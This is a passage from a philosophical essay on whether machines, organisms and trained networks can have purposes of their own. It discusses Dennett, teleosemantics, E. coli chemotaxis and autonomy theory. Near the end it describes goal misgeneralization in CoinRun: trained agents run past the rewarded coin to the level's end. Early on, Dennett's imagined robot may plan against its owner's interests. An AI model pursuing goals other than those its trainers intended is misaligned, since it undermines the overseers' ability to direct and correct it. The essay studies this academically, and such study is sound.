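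Most philosophers would accept all this, because they think a vending machine has only derived intentionality. Dennett controversially applied the same rule to people. Suppose someone secretly moves a man called Jones to a planet that has no horses but has "schmorses", different animals that look just like them. When Jones sees one, he might wrongly believe it is a horse or rightly believe it is a schmorse. People who believe in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about which he really believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett holds that if both interpretations fit equally well, there is no further fact about which he believes.

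Dennett supported this with a story about a person who wants to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The sleeper can't rely on anyone to guard the capsule for that long, and so builds a robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, bargain with other robots and make its own plans, some of which may go against the sleeper's interests. If nothing designed to serve something else can have thoughts of its own, this robot has none. But then, Dennett argued, people have none either, because natural selection designed them as survival machines for their genes. He concluded that human intentionality is derived in the same way as the robot's.

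This is a good reply to Samuel, who traced a program's intentions to its programmer. It is a weaker reply to Searle, who never claimed that being designed disqualifies a machine from having thoughts. Searle can say that the robot has no thoughts because it merely runs a program, and that people have them because of what their brains can do.

Dennett is also using "derived" in a new sense, because natural selection, unlike the writer of a shopping list, has no thoughts to pass on. He agrees that it "operates with no foresight and no purpose", and is willing to call its intentionality original only because it comes from no further source. He thinks nothing has original intentionality in Searle's sense, meaning intentionality that a mind has regardless of how anyone interprets it. His account is therefore best read as an explanation of how aboutness could arise from something that lacked it,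 which is what an answer to the postponement objection must provide.

### The intentional stance

Dennett still has to say what makes it true that the woman at her desk wants water. His answer relies on a method of prediction he calls the intentional stance, in which an observer treats something as rational, works out what it should believe and want in its circumstances, and predicts that it will do whatever those beliefs and wants make sensible. Anyone who expects the woman to try the second cupboard after finding the first one empty is using this method. On Dennett's view, something has beliefs and desires if its behaviour has a pattern that makes such predictions succeed. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, points out that this requires no particular history or inner workings, which could be just an enormous table listing a response to every stimulus.

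Critics complain that this leaves purpose up to the observer. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett notes that they have attacked, "often intemperately", the idea that people are free to choose whether to adopt the stance. If people were free to choose, a marble would want to reach the bottom of its bowl whenever someone chose to describe it that way. Searle calls such cases "as-if" intentionality, which Lavazza (2018) describes in *Human Beings and Robots* as exhibiting intentionality without having it.

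Dennett can answer that the observer chooses the method but doesn't decide whether it works. When he defends talk of nature's reasons in biology, he says that people who avoid it miss a real pattern that allows predictions. Similarly, someone who refused to say that the woman wants anything would have trouble predicting where she would go if the tap ran dry, but saying that the marble wants something adds nothing to what physics already predicts about its movement in the bowl.

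Millikan has a different objection, that the stance predicts behaviour without explaining it. If every boy in a room was born on a weekday, and Johnny is one of them, then he was born on a weekday, but this doesn't explain why he was. She also asks why anyone should expect behaviour that has looked rational so far to keep looking rational. Suppose the ink marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper match some streets in Stockholm. This is no reason to expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city, unless somebody drew the marks as a map. Similarly, she argues, anyone who predicts behaviour from the intentional stance tacitly assumes that natural selection, or something it produced, designed the creature to behave rationally.

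Millikan is right that the pattern needs an explanation, but the explanation doesn't have to be historical. Someone who understood how the woman's brain works could expect her to go on behaving sensibly without knowing how brains evolved. Millikan needs a further argument to show that history matters to aboutness itself, and the best candidate concerns error.

### What selection favoured in the frog

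On the simplest causal theory, an inner state is about whatever causes it, which means nobody could be mistaken. If crumpled paper blowing down the street makes someone think "cat", then paper is one of the things the thought is about, so the thought is correct. A better theory has to separate what does cause a state from what is supposed to cause it. On the theory of selected functions, past selection determines what is supposed to cause the state.

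The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out Larry Wright's version from the 1970s. The function of X is Z if both of these conditions hold:

- Z is a result of X's being there.
- X is there because it results in Z.

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Defining a thing's function as the effect that explains why it is there turned out to be too loose, however. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it conducts the current, yet conducting electricity is not the grip's function. In 1991 the philosopher Karen Neander avoided such cases by requiring natural selection. She defined an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused selection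 to favour the genes for that type of organ.

Frogs flick out their tongues at anything small, dark and moving, including lead pellets that experimenters toss at them. Selection favoured this mechanism because it fed the frogs' ancestors, but pellets aren't food. If the state that triggers the snap is about what selection favoured it for tracking, a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. What counted as an error in the vending machine depended on what its owners wanted, but a frog could make this mistake even if no human ever saw it.

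It is harder to say what the frog's state is about. The main candidates are food, a fly, and a small dark moving thing. Millikan argues for food, because she thinks a signal's content depends on what its user needs. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau illustrates this principle with vervet monkeys, which run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because those are the dangers the responses suit. In the frog, the user is the system that catches prey, and it helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped.

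Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. Selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so she takes the signal to mean something small, dark and moving.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought selection could not settle what a frog's inner state is about. If flies and small dark moving things always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's thumping and pumping always go together too, but only the pumping helped animals survive. But this reply does not decide between Millikan and Neander, because ancestral frogs got food by detecting small dark things, so both the detecting and the feeding helped them survive.

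Both accounts have awkward results. Critics say that Millikan's reasoning makes the frog's signal mean "uninfected food", because snapping at an infected fly did ancestral frogs no good, and that other conditions would be added in the same way. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill every morning to see it. The habit spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's inner state means that there are fewer snorf this way, even if a kimu has never seen a snorf and would willingly approach a group of them around a red flag. Neander's account avoids this, but it implies that the frog's vision does not misrepresent the pellet. It would misrepresent something if, for example, brain damage made the frog snap at an experimenter's hand.

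Wright's distinction between goals and functions suggests a compromise. The goal of the snap might be to catch the small dark thing, while its function is to feed the frog. The frog with the pellet would then have reached its goal without benefiting. But on this view the goal depends on what the frog can detect as well as on what benefited its ancestors.

Dennett is content to say there is no single right answer about the frog. That is harder to accept about people, since the woman seems to want water in particular, not just something clear and wet. Millikan thinks selection leaves only limited vagueness in thoughts like hers. The philosopher Frances Egan is less hopeful. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she says no existing naturalistic theory picks out content as precise as people assume their thoughts have.

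Another doubt is whether selection can make anything a mistake at all. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, presents the worry that "success" and "failure" are only metaphors when applied to evolution. Some lineages die out and others do not, but no standard obliges them to survive. He quotes William James, who complained in 1890 that survival counts as a goal only for an intelligence commenting on it. Defenders of selected functions can reply that they need only a factual difference between doing what one's ancestors were selected for doing and failing to do it. This difference is enough to define error, but it doesn't explain why an error should matter to the frog. Some philosophers look for that explanation in the way living things maintain themselves.

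### A man with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. But Davidson concluded that Swampman "can't recognize anything" (quoted in Millikan 2014, *On Swampkinds*), because it never came to know anything in the first place.

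Davidson was thinking of Swampman's lack of learning. On the theory of selected functions, his lack of ancestors matters too, because it means that his heart is not for pumping blood and no state of his brain is for tracking anything. If he walks to the kitchen, goes round a chair and pours a glass of water, then on this theory he doesn't do it in order to drink. Many people find this unbelievable. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers who favour naturalistic theories, in which Swampman was the most important reason they didn't accept this theory.

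Everyone can agree that Swampman doesn't remember Davidson's childhood, since he didn't live through it. The dispute is over whether he can have any true or false thoughts at all, such as that there is a glass in front of him.

One way to defend the theory is to argue that things can look designed when they aren't. The philosopher Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that accidentally assembles a copy of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to show anything, so it isn't broken, even though people would be tempted to say it is. This argument is persuasive about functions but less so about thoughts, because many philosophers believe that conscious experience depends only on the present state of the body. If they are right, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and it will presumably seem to him that he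 sees something red, which is already a state about something. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that Swampman would have experiences, which many people will find even harder to believe.

Defenders also compare thought with water. A liquid with a different chemical composition would not be water, even if everyone called it water, and Swampman's states might resemble thoughts in the same superficial way. If so, the impression that Swampman thinks doesn't refute the theory. But chemists had good evidence that water is H₂O, and defenders need comparable evidence that thought depends on history.

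Millikan argues from how sciences classify things. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because common ancestry and continuing selection keep frogs alike. Swampman resembles human beings only through his accidental likeness to Davidson, so she argues that human psychology is not about him. She even says that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. But a prediction that he will walk round the chair would come true for the same immediate reason as it would for Davidson, because of how his brain is connected to his eyes and legs. A mechanistic explanation of that walk does not need to mention ancestors.

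Dennett dismisses such cases. In a passage Millikan quotes, he compares them with asking physicists whether they would call something a magnet if it attracted iron without the usual internal alignment. The physicists, he suggests, would have more important things to worry about. But he doesn't need to dismiss Swampman, because the intentional stance predicts Swampman's trip to the kitchen as well as it would have predicted Davidson's.

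### What a machine would need

Unlike Swampman, actual machines have a history. Engineers build robots for reasons, and even an exact copy of a robot has a history through the original. The household robot may contain a stored pattern that its makers chose because it matches glasses of water. If the robot brings back a vase, the pattern has malfunctioned, whereas the water cycle merely works differently when the oceans warm. Coelho Mollo argues in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* that computing systems, including designed ones, can have the kind of function that allows for malfunction.

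But the robot's makers already had thoughts about glasses when they chose the pattern, so its aboutness may still be borrowed from theirs. Dretske believed that a machine could overcome this by learning. He told Dennett that people could in principle create an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning, after which a wrong response counts as an error rather than part of the lesson. Dennett replied that if learning can give states a meaning, evolution can do the same for innate states. On the historical view, then, a robot needs a past in which something favoured its inner states for what they tracked, and its owner's wishes may not be enough. Whether training an AI system counts as this kind of selection is disputed.

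Searle thinks such a history would help only if it produced a machine with the brain's causal powers, and engineers cannot aim for these until someone identifies them. Dennett requires only a pattern of behavior that people can reliably predict by assuming that the robot wants to fetch water, even after someone has rearranged the cupboards. He thinks a robot with that pattern wants to fetch water in the only sense that anyone, including a person, wants anything.

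## A swimming bacterium: whether only living things have purposes of their own

A frog that snaps at too many lead pellets will starve, which may be why its errors matter to it. Some philosophers think that living things, even bacteria, differ from machines because their errors matter to them in this way. *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, finds food by a mechanism that engineers could easily copy. These philosophers would say that the bacterium has a purpose of its own in looking for food, which the copy would lack.

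### How the bacterium finds food

*E. coli* swims by rotating six to eight stiff filaments called flagella, as *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* describes, but it cannot steer. When the flagella turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell "tumbles", staying in the same place but turning to face a new direction. A run lasts about a second on average and covers about 35 micrometres, and a tumble lasts about a tenth of a second.

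The bacterium finds food because it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. If nothing influenced its tumbles, it would wander at random. When its receptors bind certain food molecules, they inhibit an enzyme, CheA, which otherwise activates the protein that makes the flagella turn clockwise. Suppose runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds, runs away from it last 1 second, and the cell swims at 35 micrometres per second. One run of each kind then leaves the cell 17.5 micrometres nearer the food.

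To detect a rise, the cell compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*. Its record of the earlier concentration consists of methyl groups, small chemical tags that one enzyme adds to the receptors and another removes. A much longer memory would be of little use, because collisions with water molecules can turn a running cell by up to 90 degrees in ten seconds.

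The tags also reset the comparison. In a simplified version, the memory moves halfway to the current concentration every second. Suppose the concentration jumps from 10 units to 20 and stays there.

| Second | Concentration | Memory | Difference | Tumbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Usual rate |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | Much rarer |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 5 | Rarer |
| 3 | 20 | 17.5 | 2.5 | Slightly rarer |
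| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 0 | Usual rate |

Biologists call this return to the usual rate perfect adaptation. As *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* explains, it makes the response depend only on changes in concentration, so the same mechanism works in both rich and poor surroundings. If the concentration instead rises by 2 units every second, the memory lags behind, and the difference settles at 4. This lag keeps the cell running in a good direction, although the same kind of lag was a fault in the torpedo that chased a moving ship.

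According to *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics*, one or two equations can often describe the signalling that governs this movement, although some detailed models use up to 158. A toy boat with one chemical sensor, a simple memory and a motor that sometimes spins it round could follow the same rule. If the bacterium has a purpose that the boat lacks, the way it searches cannot be the reason.

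### Things that make their own parts

Kant proposed a difference between organisms and artefacts in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He imagined someone finding a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of a deserted beach. Natural forces could have arranged the sand in countless other ways, so the finder would suspect a designer. Organisms are improbable in the same way, but unlike artefacts they also grow, repair themselves and reproduce. Kant called them natural purposes, meaning that their parts produce and maintain one another, whereas the wheels of a watch only move one another. In *E. coli*, enzymes build the membrane, the membrane keeps the enzymes together, and receptors help the cell reach the food it uses to make enzymes and membrane.

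Kant drew a cautious conclusion. On one reading that Nahas reports, he thought people can conceive of purposiveness only by analogy with their own. The philosopher Hans Jonas went further in the 1960s, when he criticized Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. He considered a pilot steering a ship. Most people would say the purpose is the pilot's, but on an account based on inputs and outputs, it must belong to the pilot and ship together. If an automatic device replaces the pilot, the purpose must likewise belong to the device and ship together.

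Jonas objected that staying on course is only a means to some further end, which the description of the feedback leaves out. If the pilot is following orders, the end is the commander's, and the commander's purpose needs explaining. This resembles the postponement objection, but Jonas directed it at feedback rather than souls. He thought the regress stops only at "the ends by which we live", which he traced to metabolism. A stone goes on existing without doing anything, but an organism must keep taking in matter and energy to exist, so its own survival is its first goal. A feedback device has nothing like this at stake. A machine that overcorrects only swings back and forth, but a patient with a damaged cerebellum who spills the water has failed to get a drink.

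Jonas's evidence is harder to accept than his contrast. He held that people recognise metabolism as purposive because they are alive themselves, and that a disembodied observer would miss this. Nobody can check this about a bacterium. In 1972 the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela also described organisms as systems that continually produce their own parts and boundary, and called this self-production autopoiesis. But they concluded that biology could do without purposes, since purposes play no part in producing anything. Varela changed his mind after reading Jonas, although his description of the organism stayed the same. So the facts about self-production alone do not settle whether organisms have purposes.

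### Norms from the conditions of survival

With the autonomy theory, Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno and others try to reach Jonas's conclusion without relying on inner experience. Its central notion is a constraint, which channels a process without being changed by it while the process runs. The cylinder of a car engine is a constraint because it directs the force of the burning fuel against the piston. The engine doesn't use that force to build cylinders, whereas the constraints in an organism channel energy into making and repairing constraints. Mossio and Moreno call a set of constraints closed if each one depends directly on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it.

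Such a system exists only because of what it does, so on the autonomy theory its continued existence is its goal and the source of its norms. The receptors of *E. coli* ought to respond to food because the rest of the cell depends on their doing so. The cell also swims towards an indigestible synthetic relative of the amino acid aspartate, and this counts as an error regardless of what any owner wants. Functions on this theory depend only on a system's present organisation, unlike on the theory that they come from natural selection, so Swampman's heart would be for pumping from its first beat.

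A candle flame is a difficult case because it helps maintain itself, using its heat to vaporise the wax it burns. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama distinguish such simple structures from organisms, which produce their own parts. The philosopher Mark Bickhard adds that organisms maintain their ability to maintain themselves. For example, *E. coli* changes how it swims when food becomes scarce, while a flame can't search for more wax when its candle runs low.

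This gives a factual meaning to the claim that the bacterium has something at stake. Some events would end the organisation that its own activity maintains, and its behaviour tends to prevent them. It doesn't follow that the bacterium cares whether they happen. People who think nothing can matter to a creature without feelings will not accept that starvation is bad for *E. coli*, and the theory gives them no reason to.

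### What it takes to act for an end

Having norms is not yet the same as acting for an end. Barandiaran and Rama set out three requirements for genuinely teleological behaviour:

- Initiation: the behaviour begins in relation to a goal, or comes to be shaped by one. Someone who finds a 50-euro note on a walk was not walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
- Modulation: the agent can compensate for disturbances and switch to another method if something blocks the first.
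- Termination: success leads on to something else. Failure leads to another attempt, a different method, or giving up in favour of a goal that makes sense given the agent's other goals.

Their example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. The guest tries the refrigerator, the pantry, a shop and finally a café, then goes back to look for the glass. Each of these goals serves a wider one, so a failure affects what the guest does next.

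The second requirement covers plasticity and persistence, which even a marble has. The third requires something more. A robot that stops after finishing a task may simply have reached its last instruction, and a faulty washing machine may repeat its program forever without getting any closer to a goal. The third requirement also separates goals from the states things end up in, since otherwise every organism's main goal would be to die.

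But a household robot could try the second cupboard, report that there are no glasses and start on its next errand. Barandiaran and Rama would still deny that its goals are its own, because for them an agent's goals belong to a precarious network of activities on which its identity depends. They would exclude the robot because it doesn't maintain itself, not because of how it behaves. The bacterium does maintain itself, but nothing in its swimming clearly marks a search as finished or abandoned. Barandiaran and Rama wrote their requirements for animals with nervous systems, and *E. coli* may have norms without meeting them.

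### Tools and their users

Nahas has another reason for treating organisms and artefacts differently. He argues that many scientists tried to explain the purposes of organisms by comparing them with machines, although the purposes of machines already presuppose agents. On his account, stating a thing's function explains why it takes part in an agent's activity and so contributes to the agent's goal. A rock is for hammering while a camper drives in tent pegs with it, and it loses that function when the camper throws it away. Nahas draws on the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who pointed out that early machines such as pulleys were plainly extensions of the people who worked them. This became easy to forget only when machines had their own store of energy.

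If Nahas is right about functions, an artefact cannot have had the first purpose in the world. But his argument doesn't show that a thing with a function for someone else has no purposes of its own. People bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, but a sheepdog also wants food. To show that no artefact could have purposes of its own, Nahas needs an account of what makes something an agent.

### Goals that do not serve survival

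An account based on self-maintenance doesn't easily explain actions that work against survival. Nahas mentions smoking and suicide, as well as whistling, which makes no difference to survival either way. Salmon wear themselves out swimming upriver to spawn. Some autonomy theorists explain the salmon's behaviour by counting parents and offspring as parts of one organisation that maintains itself across generations, but this doesn't explain smoking.

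Another reply is that habits maintain themselves too. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, which guides the water that cuts it deeper. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but that a person's many connected habits form an identity with its own conditions for continuing. On this view, someone might risk their health to remain the person they are. Nahas objects that if habits exist for their own repetition, we would wave to a waiter in order to be able to wave again, when we obviously do it to get the waiter's attention. He also objects that the goal would belong to the habit and not to the person, as in alien hand syndrome, in which a hand acts against its owner's will. Assigning goals to the whole network of habits partly answers this second objection, but it doesn't explain why someone would die to save a stranger, since that ends the network too.

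Nahas prefers to say that agents pursue a way of life, such as a hawk's, and that their goals need not all reduce to survival. This fits people better, but he acknowledges that it may leave unclear which systems count as agents.

Autonomy theorists could instead separate what makes something an agent from what it aims at. A company has to stay solvent to pursue anything, but its directors can bankrupt it for a cause. Similarly, self-maintenance might make the rescuer an agent without being the rescuer's goal. This seems to be the best reply, but it weakens one common argument against machines. If agents can have goals that do nothing for them, the fact that the robot has no use for water doesn't show that the errand isn't its purpose.

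### Whether living agency is beyond algorithms

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, accept the autonomy theory's account of agency and add a stronger claim. They argue that no algorithm, meaning no process that a Turing machine could carry out, can do everything that organisms do. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent:

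1. Organisms find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from a fixed set of categories, so it can find only what those categories already contain, at least implicitly.
4. Therefore some of what organisms do is beyond any algorithm.

Their main example is an engine block, which someone might use as a paperweight or to crack coconuts on its corners. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight does not imply that it will open a coconut. A robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but they argue that the robot would have no way of knowing that this was progress. They think even bacteria must have some ability to exploit new opportunities, though probably a much more limited one. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), Jaeger also contrasts the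 "large world" of organisms with the small world of an algorithm, which stays small however much data it is trained on.

The second premise is plausible, but it gives little support to the third. A rule can cover cases that nobody has listed, as von Neumann said of armour plate. A program also doesn't have to deduce one use from another. Both uses depend on the block's weight, hardness and shape, and a program could try out actions in a simulation that includes these properties. Roli and colleagues grant that a program could find the use if someone supplied suitable properties and rules, but they deny that this would be a real discovery.

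That makes the claim hard to test. In Avida, a computer simulation of evolution, digital organisms evolve to use new sources of food. Roli and colleagues discount this because the programmers had made those sources edible from the start. But the laws of chemistry also made sugars a possible food before any bacterium had the enzymes to digest them, so it is unclear why the bacteria's use of sugars would count as new if the digital organisms' use of their food does not.

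Roli and colleagues also say that a program's outputs depend only on its inputs, not on the history of its internal organisation. A forum comment, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects that the weights a model learns in training are such a history. The same is true of the weights in Samuel's checkers program, whereas the memory that guides *E. coli* covers only a few seconds. The bacterium's swimming is a poor example of something beyond algorithms, since a computer can easily solve the equations that describe it.

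The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had made a related argument in *Life Itself* (1991). He held that in an organism every productive part is itself a product of the organism, and that no machine can have this property. Hardware determines what software does, but only more hardware can produce hardware, so a machine always has some part that nothing in it produces. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) gives Rosen's loop as three equations:

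- *B* = *f*(*A*): metabolism, *f*, turns raw material *A* into products *B*.
- *f* = Φ(*B*): a repair process, Φ, renews the metabolism from those products.
- Φ = β(*f*): a further process, β, renews the repair process.

To avoid needing another process to renew β, Rosen had the products *B* do the work of β. Although the equations look circular, they have a solution in the lambda calculus, a formal system that can compute exactly what Turing machines can. Roli and colleagues accept that a program can model Rosen's loop. *Closing the Loop* (2024) defends Rosen against critics who, it says, misunderstand what he meant by simulation, and points out that his 1991 book never uses the term "computable".

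*In defense of mechanism* (Wells, 2006) replies to Rosen that closed causal loops are essential to machines. But parts can influence one another in a loop without building one another, as in a thermostat. Von Neumann's self-copying automaton is a better counterexample because it builds a new version of each of its parts.

Whether living agency is algorithmic and whether it requires self-maintenance are separate questions. A program can model Rosen's loop without keeping anything in existence. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) illustrates this with Searle's example of a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet. Conversely, a physical machine might rebuild itself even if a computer could predict everything it did. So the autonomy theory could be right about what purposes require even if Roli and colleagues are wrong about algorithms.

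### A robot that keeps itself going

Suppose the household robot finds its own electricity, makes new joints from scrap and replaces its chips before they fail. Without this work it would soon break down for good. It seems to meet the autonomy theory's main condition, although nobody would call it alive in the ordinary sense.

One fair objection is that existing robots are nothing like this. Canguilhem stressed that machines need people to watch over and mend them, and a robot that drives to its charger still depends on factories for its parts. But organisms also depend on things they don't make, such as the vitamins in people's food, so the difference seems to be one of degree. Another objection is that a robot can be off for a year and then work again, whereas an organism has to keep going. But laboratories store *E. coli* in freezers for years and then revive it, so uninterrupted activity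 cannot be the requirement.

*From Maps to Metabolism*, following Rosen, implies that no such robot is possible, because the closure of a cell's reactions is not mechanistic, even if each reaction is. Rosen's argument does not give this claim enough support. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, take a more moderate position within the same tradition. They say that ends grounded in a system's own organisation are not enough by themselves to distinguish every organism from every possible machine. They treat autonomy, goal-directedness and agency as separate conditions, and propose ways of testing for them in artificial systems as well as in cells. On this approach the robot could have purposes of its own, and the theory would restrict purposes to things that maintain themselves, whether or not they are alive.

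Even then, self-maintenance gives the robot the purpose of keeping itself in working order. Fetching water would still be its owner's purpose, unless the robot's survival came to depend on that errand, for instance because the owner let it recharge only afterward. The robot might also acquire other goals of its own, as people do, but the theory would have to explain how.

The robot's origin might still be a reason to deny that it has purposes of its own. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, agrees with Aristotle that natural things have an inner source of their characteristic changes and artefacts do not. A wooden bed, for example, burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie says that AI systems likewise have ends imposed from outside, even when they contain feedback loops and modify themselves. But a machine that rebuilt itself might have the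 inner source of change that Aristotle says a bed lacks.

López-Díaz and Gershenson note that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. But suppose biologists assembled an *E. coli* cell from bottled chemicals, and it swam, fed and divided exactly like a natural one. According to the autonomy theory, a thing's purposes depend only on how it is organised now, so both cells would have the same purposes. Those who separate organisms from artefacts could answer that the new cell is an organism, even though it was manufactured. But "artefact" would then mean something without purposes of its own, and it would be true by definition that artefacts have none.

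## Trained agents and language models: whether a learned goal is a purpose

A manufactured cell would at least have to maintain itself. Most AI systems have no such task, and many also lack anything like the fixed term that made Samuel's checkers program count pieces. These systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well, but nobody writes a goal into them. Engineers therefore know what they rewarded, but may not know what goal the trained network has, if it has one.

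### How reward changes a network

In reinforcement learning, a network receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and responds with an action. A separate program computes a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The reward is usually not an input to the network, so after training, engineers can switch off the program that computes it and the network will play as before.

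Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how a method called Q-learning deals with this. The system keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will eventually follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate by some fraction of this error:

R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

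R is the reward just received, Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a door leads to a treasure worth 10 points, and opening the door earns nothing. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction removes half the error. On the first visit, opening the door produces no error, but taking the treasure produces an error of 10, so the estimate for taking it rises to 5. On the second visit, opening the door produces an error of 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and the estimate for opening it rises to 2.25. The system now favours opening the door because of what tends to follow, although no one programmed it to open doors.

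Butlin thinks a reinforcement learner is an agent because its actions affect what it encounters next, and it learns to take some of them for the sake of later rewards. He starts from Dretske's view that an agent must have learned to respond to some feature of its surroundings through an inner state that indicates the feature. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, meets this condition without pursuing any goal. It learned from examples labelled with the right answer, and its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

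On this view, a language model might become an agent partway through its training. It first learns to predict the next word of existing text, a task closer to AlexNet's. Many models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where they can run code, see the result and try again. Butlin's criterion can be used to judge whether a system has goals, but not to identify them, and experiments with a simple video game show how hard identifying them can be.

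### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on many different levels, giving a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the trained network still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system's abilities carry over to new conditions but it pursues something other than what its trainers rewarded.

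A network that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could come from the trained network being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, a success rate of almost 60 per cent might have looked like evidence of a weak interest in coins.

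The network might have learned to head for the wall, since the coin had always been beside one. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time. Their training method also used a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Training with one reward therefore produced one component that tended to move right and another that assigned high value to positions near the wall, and neither was directed at the coin.

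Moving right is an odd sort of goal, because a goal is a state of affairs and "right" is a direction with no end point. One could say that the network has only a habit of heading right and a set of skills for getting past obstacles. The habit is flexible enough to work in levels the network has never seen, but flexibility alone doesn't make it a goal, because the marble in the bowl also reaches the bottom from new starting points.

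In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in the training had separated colour from shape, so the researchers could not have predicted its choice from the reward, but the network's weights already determined what it would do.

More varied training made the CoinRun network much more likely to go for the coin, even when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them wherever they were placed.

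### Whether training settles what the goal was

If a frog's inner state is about food because of past selection, the network's goal might be the coin because of past training. The network's tendency to run right exists because running right led to the coin, which brought the reward. That fits Larry Wright's definition of a function. A network that runs past the coin would then be making a mistake, like the frog that swallows a lead pellet.

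One could object that evolution selects among many varied organisms, whereas training usually adjusts a single network repeatedly. This difference matters to philosophers who define functions by natural selection, as Neander did, but less on Wright's definition, which requires only that the tendency exist because of its effect.

This case raises almost the same dispute as the frog. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always went together in training, but only the coin caused the reward. Followers of Millikan can therefore say that the tendency to run right is for getting coins. Neander's followers can answer that training cannot have favoured a sensitivity to coins in a network that never responded to them. The compromise suggested for the frog is also possible here. On that view, the function of running right is to get the coin, while the network's goal, if it has one, is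 to get as far right as possible.

This seems the better description, because it is how people describe themselves. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, but people care more about things such as food and love. People don't conclude from this that a couple using contraception are mistaken about what they want. Selection explains why people have their desires, but those desires can still be for something other than leaving descendants.

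A historical account also implies that two identical networks can differ in whether they have a goal. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the trained network. The two networks would play identically in every level, but on Butlin's account only the original would have a goal, because only it was trained. This is the Swampman case applied to software, and the conclusion is no easier to accept here.

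The experiment counts against Samuel's claim that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's. The programmers wanted the network to reach the coin, but it learned to run right, even past the coin. It doesn't follow that running right is the network's own purpose. A cart with a bent wheel pulls to the left although nobody meant it to, and it has no purpose in doing so.

### A score for goal-directedness

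*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how far a system is pursuing a goal. It starts from Dennett's idea that something has a goal to the extent that treating it as having one helps to predict it. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares a prediction that assumes the system is pursuing a certain goal with one that assumes it chooses at random.

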